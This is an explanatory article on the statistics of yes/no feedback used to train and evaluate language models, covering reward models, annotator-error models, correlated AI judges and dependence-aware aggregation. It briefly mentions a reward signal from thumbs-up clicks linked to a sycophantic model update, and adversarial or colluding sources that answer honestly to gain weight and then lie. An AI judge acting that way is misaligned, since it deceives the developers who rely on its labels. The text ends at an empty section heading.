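# Learning from binary feedback when the people and models giving it are correlated or adversarial

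## How binary feedback is modelled as independent coin flips

Binary feedback is a judgement with two possible values, such as yes or no, pass or fail, or this answer or that one. AI developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to rank finished systems against one another. It comes from paid labellers, ordinary users, hired experts and, increasingly, other AI models. A *source* is anyone or anything that supplies feedback. Some sources only report on a matter of fact, such as whether a program runs. Others are *principals*, who have interests of their own and whose wishes the system should serve.

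Most statistical methods for turning these judgements into a training signal treat each label as an independent coin flip whose bias depends on the item judged. This makes it possible to combine evidence by multiplying the labels' probabilities, and to use many mediocre sources in place of one good one. But real sources copy one another, share blind spots, have different preferences and sometimes try to manipulate the result.

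### Where yes/no judgements enter

A simple example of binary feedback is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company used these clicks as an additional reward signal when it trained the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It says the company also uses them to compare candidate models in A/B tests, where a small number of users get the new version.

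Comparisons have been used in training for longer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function, which scores every behaviour, to the answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train the system by trial and error towards a higher score. OpenAI applied the method to a language model, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. For evaluation, the contractors also ticked yes/no boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice.

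More recently, language models have taken over part of the judging. A developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge model returns True or False for each criterion. In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) formalises, the reward is the criterion's weight if the judge returns True and zero otherwise, and it is used directly in reinforcement learning. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests such judges on 2,458 single-criterion checks. It defends the binary format because people can annotate yes/no criteria reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs far more subjective calibration. Human annotators supplied the test's *gold labels*, the answers counted as correct when scoring the votes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses an ensemble of AI judges as the training signal, so the problem of combining sources arises inside the training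 loop.

### The likelihood and the reward model

Write y = 1 for a yes, y = 0 for a no, and p for the probability of a yes. The *Bernoulli model* treats y as one flip of a coin with bias p. If n sources label the same item and their flips are independent, the probability of the whole record is

L(p) = ∏ p^(yᵢ) · (1 − p)^(1 − yᵢ) = p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where k is the number of yeses. The value of p that makes the record most probable is k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Only the count matters. Who said yes, and in what company, drops out of the formula.

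Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, write a comparison in the same way, as a Bernoulli draw whose bias depends on the prompt and the two answers. Since there are far more possible pairs of answers than labels, developers usually add a formula that ties the biases together. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a reward r and sets

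P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the canonical basis for a reward model. To fit one, a developer trains a neural network r_θ on triples of a prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l, and minimises

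loss(θ) = − average of log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)),

which is the Bernoulli log-likelihood with its sign reversed, averaged over the data. A pair that the network already ranks correctly by a margin of 2 costs 0.13, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin costs 2.13, so the labels that contradict the current rewards push hardest. Each of them pushes as a fresh piece of evidence.

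People who used the formula knew early on that it was idealised. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes however clear the choice is. This caps the predicted probability at 95%. They also let people declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each option, and discarded pairs that people could not compare.

The comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were not independent. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, and nine answers make 36 pairs. The team found that comparisons within one labelling task were "very correlated". When it shuffled all pairs into one dataset as separate data points, the reward model overfit in a single pass. The team solved the problem by putting all pairs from a prompt into one training step and dividing the loss by their number. The model overfit partly because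 each answer had entered up to eight separate updates, but the correlation is still a reason for caution about counting 36 labels as 36 independent flips.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that preferences are transitive: if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Ye and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, especially for labels pooled from diverse groups. They trained a model to predict the winner of a pair directly, without rewards, on the same data as a Bradley-Terry model. Accuracy on reasoning items rose from 74.2% to 80.7% with one base model and from 87.8% to 94.8% with another, while accuracy in the other categories changed by less than two points. Their approach still treats each label as an independent coin flip.

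### Several sources with their own error rates

These formulas don't record who gave a label. The simplest way to combine m sources is a majority vote, which implicitly treats all sources as equally reliable and statistically independent (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*). Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped the assumption of equal reliability. They were working with patient records, which contain measurement errors even where nobody can look up the true answer.

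In the *Dawid-Skene model* each item has a hidden true answer Y. Each source has its own error rates: for a yes/no question, one probability of voting yes when the truth is yes and another of voting yes when the truth is no. The votes then obey *conditional independence*:

P(y₁, …, y_m | Y) = P(y₁ | Y) × … × P(y_m | Y).

Votes may often agree under this rule because they all depend on the same truth. But once the truth is known, knowing one source's vote doesn't help predict another's.

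When the error rates are known, the best guess is a weighted vote. A source that is right with probability q, whether the true answer is yes or no, gets the weight log(q/(1 − q)). A 90% source therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as a 70% source, a 50% source gets zero weight, and a vote from a source below 50% counts towards the opposite answer. When the rates are unknown, expectation-maximisation can estimate them. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and scores every source against them. It then recomputes the answers with weights based on those scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In effect, this measures accuracy by agreement, so two sources that copy each other raise each other's scores.

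The votes do little to reveal that mistake. Three sources answering yes/no questions can produce eight patterns of votes, which gives seven free frequencies. The model also has seven unknowns, namely six error rates and the share of items whose true answer is yes. Fitting them leaves almost no information for testing conditional independence.

The model is still widely used. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), on estimation from noisy AI judges, lists it as the first in a line of methods for combining annotators, followed by later versions that add item difficulty and labeller quality. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to only two AI classifiers and multiplies their error rates, assuming independence. Two classifiers yield fewer frequencies than the model has unknowns, so the fit depends heavily on 400 human gold labels.

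### Nine votes

Take nine sources, each right 70% of the time, with conditional independence and an even chance beforehand that the answer is yes. The majority is right when at least five of the nine are right:

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(9 − k) = 0.901.

A majority vote of nine independent sources, each right 70% of the time, is about as accurate as one source that is right 90% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that when voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

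Each vote for yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each vote for no divides them by the same number, so the odds depend only on the margin between yes and no votes. A five-to-four split gives odds of 7 to 3, the same as a single source, and a six-to-three split gives 12.7 to 1. A unanimous vote, which should occur on about 4% of items, gives odds of (7/3)^9, or about 2,050 to 1. That figure is correct only if each of the nine votes counts in full. If eight of the sources had copied the ninth, the odds would be only 7 to 3.

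### What "i.i.d. labellers" takes for granted

Statisticians compress the model into the phrase "i.i.d. labellers", for independent and identically distributed. Separate assumptions sit inside it, and different troubles break them.

| Assumption | Meaning | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared probability per item | Every source flips the same coin for a given item | Unequal skill; principals who want different things |
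| Independence between sources | Beyond what the item explains, one vote tells nothing about another | Copying; shared training data, prompts or blind spots; collusion |
| Honest reporting | Each source reports the judgement it actually formed | Strategic, colluding and adversarial sources |

Dawid and Skene's error rates account for unequal skill but leave the model's other assumptions in place. Of these, independence is the weakest for AI judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, argue that such judges often violate it because they share training data, architectures, prompts and ways of failing. They construct a case with three judges in which a method that uses the correct error rates for each judge but ignores the dependence between them is nearly certain to pick the wrong label.

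Sources can violate the assumption of honest reporting to different degrees. A *strategic source* misreports when doing so moves the result towards what it wants. *Colluding sources* coordinate their answers, which also violates the independence assumption. An *adversarial source* may give any answers, including the ones that harm the learner most. An error rate can describe a consistently careless source, but not one that answers honestly on a thousand items to gain a high weight and then lies on an important one.

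### Why one label per item hides the problem

Suppose we draw a coin's bias B at random from a distribution with mean p. The chance of a yes on one flip is the average of B, which is p, so a single flip is an ordinary Bernoulli variable whatever the distribution of B. But if we flip the same coin twice, the chance of two yeses is the average of B², which equals p² + Var(B). Two independent flips with a fixed bias of p would give p².

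Suppose three quarters of the items are plain, and each of the nine sources is right on them with probability 0.9. The remaining quarter contain a trap, and each source is right on them with probability 0.1. Within each type of item, the flips are independent. A single vote is still right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, as before. But the majority of nine is right on only 75% of items instead of 90.1%, because nearly all the sources are wrong together on the trap items. The odds that a unanimous verdict is right are now 3 to 1, compared with 2,050 to 1 under the independent model. The Bernoulli model matches each source's overall accuracy but gets the joint distribution of their labels wrong, and this error can't be detected when each item has only one label.

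In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) code each comparison as +1 or −1 and separate three quantities: the average preference μ; the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance between people in their typical answer; and α, the share of responses that would be ties or abstentions if the form allowed them. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine μ but leave a whole region of possible values for τ and α. A record that looks like a fair coin may come from people who all waver, from two camps with fixed and opposite views, or from people who have no preference and click at random. If two populations produce the same distribution of responses, no test on such data can tell them apart with a worst-case error below one half.

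Richer data can reveal τ and α. If the same people answer the same question twice, the covariance of their two answers equals τ. Equivalently, the rate at which two different people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person disagrees with himself by exactly τ/2. An abstain button reveals α. The supporting experiments are simulations built from the proofs, so they confirm the algebra but don't test how real labellers behave. The result also requires a person's two answers to be independent given that person's views. Someone who remembers his first answer and repeats it will look more settled than he is. Repeated answers from one person also can't reveal that an item misleads many sources at once, which requires several sources to label the same item.

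Such data are scarce because they are expensive to collect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, for cost reasons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without information on which annotator gave which label, no estimator that minimises an average loss over the data can consistently recover how much reward differences vary between users.

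The ambiguity affects how one interprets ordinary accuracy figures. Ye and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry reward models in practice predict about 70% of labels, and take this as a sign that the model captures human preference poorly. Yet InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They would agree at that rate if every label were the flip of a coin weighted 84 to 16, in which case a perfect predictor would match 84% of labels. They would also agree at that rate if they were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, in which case a perfect predictor would match only 73%. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a score near 70% is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry in particular.

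### One true answer, or several principals

Suppose nine people compare a short answer with a long one, and six choose the short one. If they were asked which answer gives the correct date, at least three of them made a mistake, and the odds that the majority is right are 12.7 to 1, assuming each person is independently right 70% of the time. If they were asked which answer they would rather read, nobody made a mistake. The split then shows how their preferences differ, and the odds are meaningless because there is no correct choice.

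Recovering one true answer and serving several principals are different aims that need different statistics. The first means estimating Y from the votes, treating disagreement as error and scoring the result against gold labels. The second means learning what each principal wants and then choosing a rule for trading off their wishes. Methods made for the first aim will run on data from the second without signalling a problem. For example, if some people have a stable minority taste, the Dawid-Skene procedure assigns them high error rates because they keep departing from the inferred truth, and more data only reduces the uncertainty in that estimate.

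Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective truth does not always exist, and give medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic evaluation as examples. The InstructGPT researchers doubted whether a system should follow the average labeller. They suggested that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labellers from that group might deserve more weight. Labellers' error rates cannot determine that weight. Many real judgements also mix correctness with preference, as when a single click on a medical answer reflects both whether it is right and whether its tone was welcome. Saravanan and colleagues frame the practical choice as whether to average out disagreement, personalise, or ask again, and show that anonymous binary labels alone are not enough to decide.

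Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how much data the second aim requires when ranking AI models by their average usefulness to a population. With one comparison per user, even an unlimited number of users reveals only the average chance of winning, which can favour a model with lower average utility. The number of repeated comparisons needed from the same user on the same task grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case, and one of their algorithms needs only a constant number of repeats on average. The theory assumes that each user follows Bradley-Terry with a known noise level and answers each repeat independently. Public platforms collect too few repeats to meet even this requirement.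 In the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each across all tasks and pairs of models.

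## How correlation reduces the evidence in a set of votes

Suppose the question has one true answer, so every vote is either right or wrong. If the sources tend to be wrong on the same items, a second vote partly repeats the first, and nine votes contain less evidence than multiplying the odds implies. How much less depends on how strongly the sources' mistakes are correlated.

### The effective number of votes

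Let X = 1 when a source is right about an item and X = 0 when it is wrong. If each of m sources is right with probability p, each X has variance v = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between the X's of any two sources. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are right on exactly the same items. We use the X's rather than the raw votes because competent sources tend to vote alike even when their errors are independent.

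The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are m variances of v and m(m − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ρv each, so

Var(average) = [m·v + m(m − 1)·ρv] / m² = (v/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent votes would give v/m. The m correlated votes are therefore as precise as

m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this is their *effective number of votes*. As m grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

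The formula comes from survey statistics. Interviewing several people in one household or village is cheaper than interviewing the same number scattered across a country, but neighbours resemble one another, which increases the variance of the survey's estimates. In his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, Leslie Kish called the factor of this increase the design effect, and divided the sample size by it to get an effective sample size.

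| Sources | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |

With ρ = 0.4, nine votes count as 2.1 independent votes, and no panel, however large, counts as more than 2.5. That correlation is realistic for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean of 0.39 in one panel of nine. Weak correlation also matters when there are many sources. At ρ = 0.05, a hundred votes count as only 17, though three still count as 2.7.

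Real pairs of sources don't all have the same correlation. The formula still holds exactly for the average of the votes if ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs and the sources are equally accurate. As a check that does not assume equal correlations, Kohli divides m by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ when all pairs have the same correlation. The two methods gave 2.18 and 2.16 effective votes. For a majority vote, however, the mean correlation can be a poor summary. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) argues that no single value of ρ can describe a group whose members differ, and bounds the largest pairwise correlation instead.

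### Letting each item draw its own accuracy

The effective number of votes measures the precision of an average. It doesn't give the probability that a particular nine-to-nothing verdict is right, which requires a model of the whole pattern of votes. The simplest replacement for the Bernoulli model is the *beta-binomial*, which has two steps. Each item first draws its own accuracy θ from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) · (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Each source is then independently right about that item with probability θ. The chance that exactly k of m sources are right is

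P(k) = C(m, k) · B(a + k, b + m − k) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1.

The mean accuracy is μ = a/(a + b). Two sources are both right with probability equal to the average of θ², so the covariance between them is Var(θ), as with the coin of random bias in the previous section. For a Beta distribution Var(θ) = μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). Dividing by the variance of a single vote, μ(1 − μ), leaves

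ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

A large a + b means that accuracy hardly varies between items, and the model turns back into independent coin flips.

Take the nine sources again, each right 70% of the time, but now with ρ = 0.4. This requires a = 1.05 and b = 0.45. On most items nearly all the sources do well, but on about a quarter of items each source is more likely to be wrong than right. With an even chance beforehand that the answer is yes, the odds in favour of the majority's verdict become:

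| Split | Odds if independent | Odds if ρ = 0.4 | Share of items if independent | Share of items if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 6–3 | 12.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 29% | 14% |
| 7–2 | 69 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 27% | 16% |
| 8–1 | 377 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 16% | 19% |
| 9–0 | 2,050 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 | 4% | 37% |

Correlation makes unanimity nine times as common and far less informative. If k of the first n sources were right, the next is right with probability (a + k)/(a + b + n). The first source is right 70% of the time, the second is right 82% of the time if the first was, and the ninth is right 95% of the time if the first eight were. But if the first eight were all wrong, the ninth is probably wrong too. A ninth vote that agrees with the first eight therefore multiplies the odds that their shared answer is right by only 1.07, whereas an independent vote would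 multiply them by 2.33.

The same rule describes a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. Sven Berg and Krishna Ladha used such urns in the 1990s to model jurors who influence one another. The urn and the beta-binomial assign the same probability to every pattern of votes, so we can't tell from vote records alone whether sources copied each other or found the same items hard.

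If votes are independent, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example in which 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the split is 8–6. Under the beta-binomial, the strength of the evidence also depends on the total number of votes. Three votes to none give odds of 4.1 to 1, while six votes to three, with the same margin, give only 1.5 to 1, because three dissenting votes suggest that the item is difficult.

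These figures depend on the shape of the Beta distribution as well as on ρ. In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008), Kaniovski points out that individual accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine the joint distribution of three or more votes. Two invented panels show how much that distribution can still vary. Both have nine sources, a mean accuracy of 70% and ρ = 0.4.

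- In the first, every source is right on 48% of items, and each is right with probability 0.42 on the rest. The majority is right on 64% of items, so it does worse than a single source. A unanimous verdict has odds of about 126 to 1 of being right.
- In the second, every source is wrong on 15% of items, and each is right with probability 0.82 on the rest. The majority is right on 84% of items, yet a unanimous verdict is as likely to be wrong as right. Ordinary items rarely produce nine matching votes, and the items that fool everyone always do.

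The 7.7 to 1 figure is a far better default than 2,050 to 1, but it is still a modelling assumption. Anyone who plans to rely on unanimous verdicts should check a sample of them directly.

### Condorcet's jury theorem without independence

Condorcet's theorem has two parts, both about independent voters who are each right with the same probability p above one half. The first is that a larger group has a more accurate majority than a smaller one. The second, mentioned earlier, is that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half. *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives an example in which 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, and the majority would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions.

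The proof requires independence because it relies on individual errors cancelling out, and shared errors don't cancel. Voters can share errors without talking to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents all contact between them. The economists still read the same misleading bank figures and use the same theories. Their votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences more than one of them. A voter's accuracy then depends on the problem, like θ in the beta-binomial.

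As the number of voters grows, the majority is right on problems where θ is above one half, wrong where it is below, and even where it is exactly one half. Its accuracy therefore tends to

P(θ > ½) + ½ · P(θ = ½).

In the nine-source example, a single source is right 70% of the time, the majority of nine is right 73.6% of the time, and the majority of an unlimited panel would be right about 74.6% of the time. Voting can therefore improve accuracy by only about 4.6 percentage points, and nine votes provide 3.6 of them.

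Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, establish exactly when the limit is 100% for exchangeable votes, meaning votes whose probabilities don't change when the voters' names are swapped. By de Finetti's theorem, an unlimited sequence of such votes always behaves as if θ had been drawn first and the voters had then voted independently. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% if and only if θ is above one half with certainty. If θ is below one half on even a small share of items, the majority's accuracy can't approach 100% however many voters there are, even if their average accuracy is high.

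The first part of the theorem is more robust, but it can also fail. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if an accuracy θ of ½ + ε is at least as likely as one of ½ − ε for every ε > 0. Every Beta distribution with a > b meets this condition, and *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that the limiting majority is then strictly more accurate than one voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann also give an example that violates the condition. Half the problems are easy, with θ = 0.99, and half are slightly deceptive, with θ = 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but the accuracy of a very large group falls towards 50% because it gets almost all the deceptive problems wrong.

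Other models differ on the effect of size. Berg (1996), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting*, finds that with fairly strong pairwise dependence, extra voters aren't guaranteed to help. Kaniovski derives a model in which enlarging a positively correlated jury can hurt up to a certain size and helps beyond it. But the model allows no dependence beyond pairs, which forces the correlation below 2/(m − 1). It can't represent nine votes with ρ = 0.4, for example, so its finding that adding voters helps large juries applies only to weakly correlated ones.

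The majority can also become reliable when the effective number of votes is low. In 1989, Philip Boland and others introduced a model in which each source copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 70% of the time when judging alone. The correlation between two followers is then π². When the leader is wrong, each follower is still right with probability 0.7 × (1 − π), which is above one half if π is below 0.286. With π = 0.25, the effective number of votes can't exceed 16, yet the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as followers are added, because most followers are right even when the leader is wrong. With π = 0.3, the limit is about 11 effective votes, and the majority's accuracy approaches the leader's 70%. *Bridging Dependence* derives thresholds of this kind for voters of unequal accuracy.

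Condorcet's limit can also hold if the correlation between voters shrinks as the group grows. The variance of a large group's average is roughly the average covariance between its members, so the average approaches its expected value if that covariance shrinks to zero. Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) uses this to prove a general theorem, which extends a 1992 result of Ladha's and covers people in a social network who don't have too many connections. A large population of users might satisfy this condition, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of a growing panel of AI judges from the same few developers, since each new judge is correlated with all the existing ones.

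### Random effects and clustered standard errors

The beta-binomial gives each item one shared accuracy and treats all sources alike. Feedback data usually have more structure than that. A source may be careless on every item, and a group of sources, such as models from one developer, may stumble together on items that others find easy. A *random-effects model* adds a term for each:

log-odds that source i is right on item j = μ + sᵢ + tⱼ + g_(c(i), j),

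where c(i) is the group to which source i belongs. Here μ is the overall level, s the source's own skill, t the item's difficulty and g the group's particular trouble with that item. The model treats each kind of term as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates how wide the curve is.

The source term serves a similar purpose to Dawid and Skene's error rates, but it uses data from all the sources to estimate each one. Suppose that accuracies in a pool of labellers follow a Beta(7, 3) distribution, with a mean of 70%, and a new labeller gets five out of five checked items right. His record alone gives an estimated accuracy of 100%, but combining it with the pool's distribution lowers the estimate to (7 + 5)/(10 + 5) = 80%.

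The group term affects which sources are worth adding. Suppose there are three judges from each of three model families, with a correlation of 0.6 within a family and 0.3 between families. The mean correlation is 0.375 and the effective number of votes is 2.25. Adding a tenth judge from one of the same families raises the effective number to 2.26, while adding one from a new family raises it to 2.36. Both gains are small, but the second is about nine times the first.

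*Cluster-robust standard errors* take a different approach. They leave the estimate as it is and correct only its margin of error, without assuming any particular form of correlation. The analyst assigns the labels to clusters, such as all the labels on one item, and adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring:

standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ over clusters of (sum of (yᵢ − ȳ) within the cluster)² ).

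When sources make the same errors, those errors add up instead of cancelling, so the average is less certain. Suppose nine sources each label the same 1,000 items, and 70% of the 9,000 labels are correct. If the labels were independent, the standard error of this average accuracy would be 0.48 percentage points. If the errors of any two sources on the same item have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, it is 0.99 points, the same as from about 2,140 independent labels. Wrongly assuming independence would therefore make an inconclusive 1.5-point gap from a benchmark look decisive.

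The choice of cluster depends on what the analyst wants to generalise to. Clustering by item covers uncertainty about how the same sources would do on new items, and clustering by source covers uncertainty about how new sources would do on the same items. Two-way clustering covers both by adding the two variances and subtracting the ordinary variance, which both include. The method usually needs several dozen clusters, so it works poorly for a panel of nine judges clustered by judge.

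| Treatment | What it corrects | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Source effect | Lasting differences in skill; a few sources supplying most of the labels | Source identities, with several labels from each source |
| Item effect, including the beta-binomial | Items that are hard or misleading for everyone | At least two sources' labels on the same item |
| Group effect | Mistakes shared within a model family or a labelling team | Group membership, with several members labelling the same item |
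| Cluster-robust errors | Margins of error that are too narrow | Cluster identities, and many clusters |

Anonymous data with one label per item support none of these. The effects above all concern whether votes are correct, so estimating them also requires gold labels or further assumptions. An item effect fitted to raw yes/no votes will combine the true answer with any shared mistake about it.

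A developer can apply the same idea in training by multiplying each item's log-likelihood by 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which gives its m labels the weight of their effective number. The InstructGPT team divided the loss for each prompt by its number of comparisons, so all 36 pairs from a nine-answer ranking together had the weight of one comparison, as in the formula with ρ = 1. That is probably too little weight, because a full ranking contains more information than a single choice, but it is a much safer error than counting all 36 as independent.

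### Errors that all the sources share

In every row of the table of splits above, the same answer is more likely under both the independent and the correlated model. With any beta-binomial model where a > b, the majority's answer remains the more likely one, but with lower odds. Correcting for correlation therefore changes how much a system should rely on a label and whether a check is worthwhile, but not the label itself. A model of dependence can overturn the majority only if the sources differ in how they depend on one another. Ising and latent-factor models use these differences.

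Adding votes doesn't help either, because as a panel grows, the share of sources voting correctly on an item approaches that item's θ. If nine in ten sources tend to get the item wrong, a larger panel estimates the 10% figure more precisely and favours the wrong answer more firmly. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, prove a related result for AI judges that give scores. Averaging reduces the variance in proportion to the number of judges when their errors are independent and centred on the truth. But if each judge has some fixed chance of failing in a biased way, for example by rating everything near the maximum, the average has a bias that adding judges can't remove. A more robust statistic can help if only a minority of judges fail on each item, but not if they all fail together.

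The votes alone also don't determine how common such failures are. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, swapping a and b in the beta-binomial leaves the probability of every pattern of votes unchanged, so votes can't distinguish a panel that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 30% of the time. Telling them apart requires a *trusted sample*, a small set of items whose answers someone has checked independently of the sources. Such a sample can show that, say, one unanimous verdict in ten is wrong, and the odds can be adjusted to match, but it doesn't show which unchecked verdicts are wrong.

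## Models that represent dependence between sources

If a model represents which sources agree more than the true answer explains, it can favor the minority answer, which the beta-binomial cannot do. This dependence may come from groups of sources, hidden properties of the item, or ties between particular pairs of sources.

### Groups of sources

In a *hierarchical model*, each group of sources has a hidden opinion about the item, and its members report that opinion with some errors. The votes are independent once we know the groups' opinions.

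Suppose five sources are each right 70% of the time. Three belong to a group with a shared opinion that is right 75% of the time, and each member reports that opinion with probability 0.9. The other two judge alone. The three group members vote yes and the other two vote no. If all five were independent, the odds for yes would be 7 to 3. With the grouping, the probability of three yeses is 0.75 × 0.9³ + 0.25 × 0.1³ = 0.547 if the true answer is yes and 0.183 if it is no. The three yeses therefore multiply the odds of yes by only 3.0, while the two noes divide them by (7/3)² = 5.4, so the model favours no at 1.8 to 1. Enlarging the group wouldn't change this result, because its votes can never multiply the odds by more than 3, the odds that its shared opinion is right.

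In 2016, Jaffe, Shaham and others studied models that arrange sources in a tree of groups. Balasubramanian and colleagues think these models suit workers who cluster by organisation but fit AI judges poorly. One judge may share training data with a second and a prompt template with a third, and a tree can't represent both ties.

### Hidden factors

A *latent-factor model* attributes shared errors to a hidden property z of the item, such as the length of an answer. Each source has its own sensitivity λⱼ to it:

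log-odds that source j votes yes = ηⱼ(Y) + λⱼ·z,

where ηⱼ(Y) depends on the true answer Y. The votes are independent once we know both Y and z. If three judges have a large λ for length and two have none, the model discounts the three when they all approve a long answer.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring such a factor can reduce accuracy no matter how many sources vote. In a simple case of their model, every source is right about an item with log-odds 1 + z, where z is shared by all sources and follows a standard normal distribution. Each source is then right about 70% of the time across items. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand and 73% of a very large panel votes yes. The correct odds for yes are e² = 7.4 to 1, and adding more sources doesn't change them. A rule that assumes independence gives odds of about 10¹⁷ to 1 when 73 of just 100 sources vote yes.

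Both rules choose yes here, but they can disagree when yes is rare. If the true answer is yes for only 10% of items, the best rule chooses yes only when more than 75% of the votes are yes. With enough sources, the rule that assumes independence chooses yes whenever a majority votes yes, because its inflated odds outweigh the prior. Its error rate approaches 15.9%, compared with 7.0% for the best rule and 10% for always answering no.

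### One coupling per pair

The *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each pair of sources its own parameter. Let yⱼ be 1 if source j votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and let t be the true answer, also 1 or 0. The probability of a whole pattern of votes is

P(y₁, …, y_m | Y = t) = (1/Z(t)) · exp( Σⱼ hⱼ(t)·yⱼ + Σ_(j<k) W_jk(t)·yⱼ·y_k ),

where Z(t) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1. The *field* hⱼ(t) is the log-odds that source j votes yes when all the others vote no. The *coupling* W_jk(t) is the amount that a yes from source k adds to those log-odds. A coupling of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, a negative coupling makes joint yeses rarer, and if all couplings are zero the votes are conditionally independent.

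Let π be the share of items whose true answer is yes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of yes after seeing the votes are log(π/(1 − π)) plus the difference between the log-probabilities of the pattern under the two answers:

log-odds of yes = b + Σⱼ [hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0)]·yⱼ + Σ_(j<k) [W_jk(1) − W_jk(0)]·yⱼ·y_k,

with b = log(π/(1 − π)) + log(Z(0)/Z(1)). If the couplings are the same for both true answers, the last sum disappears and the best rule is a weighted vote. The couplings still matter, because they affect b and because the weights are differences between fields, which aren't the weights that we would get from each source's separate error rates.

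If the couplings differ with the true answer, products of votes remain and the rule is quadratic, so it also depends on which pairs voted yes together. Suppose two judges each vote yes half the time whatever the true answer is, but they agree on 90% of items when it is no and on 10% when it is yes. Two yeses then have probability 0.45 under no and 0.05 under yes, so they favor no by 9 to 1. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a pair like this, plus a third judge who votes no, to show how a two-to-one majority for yes can be evidence for no.

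### A worked example with three annotators

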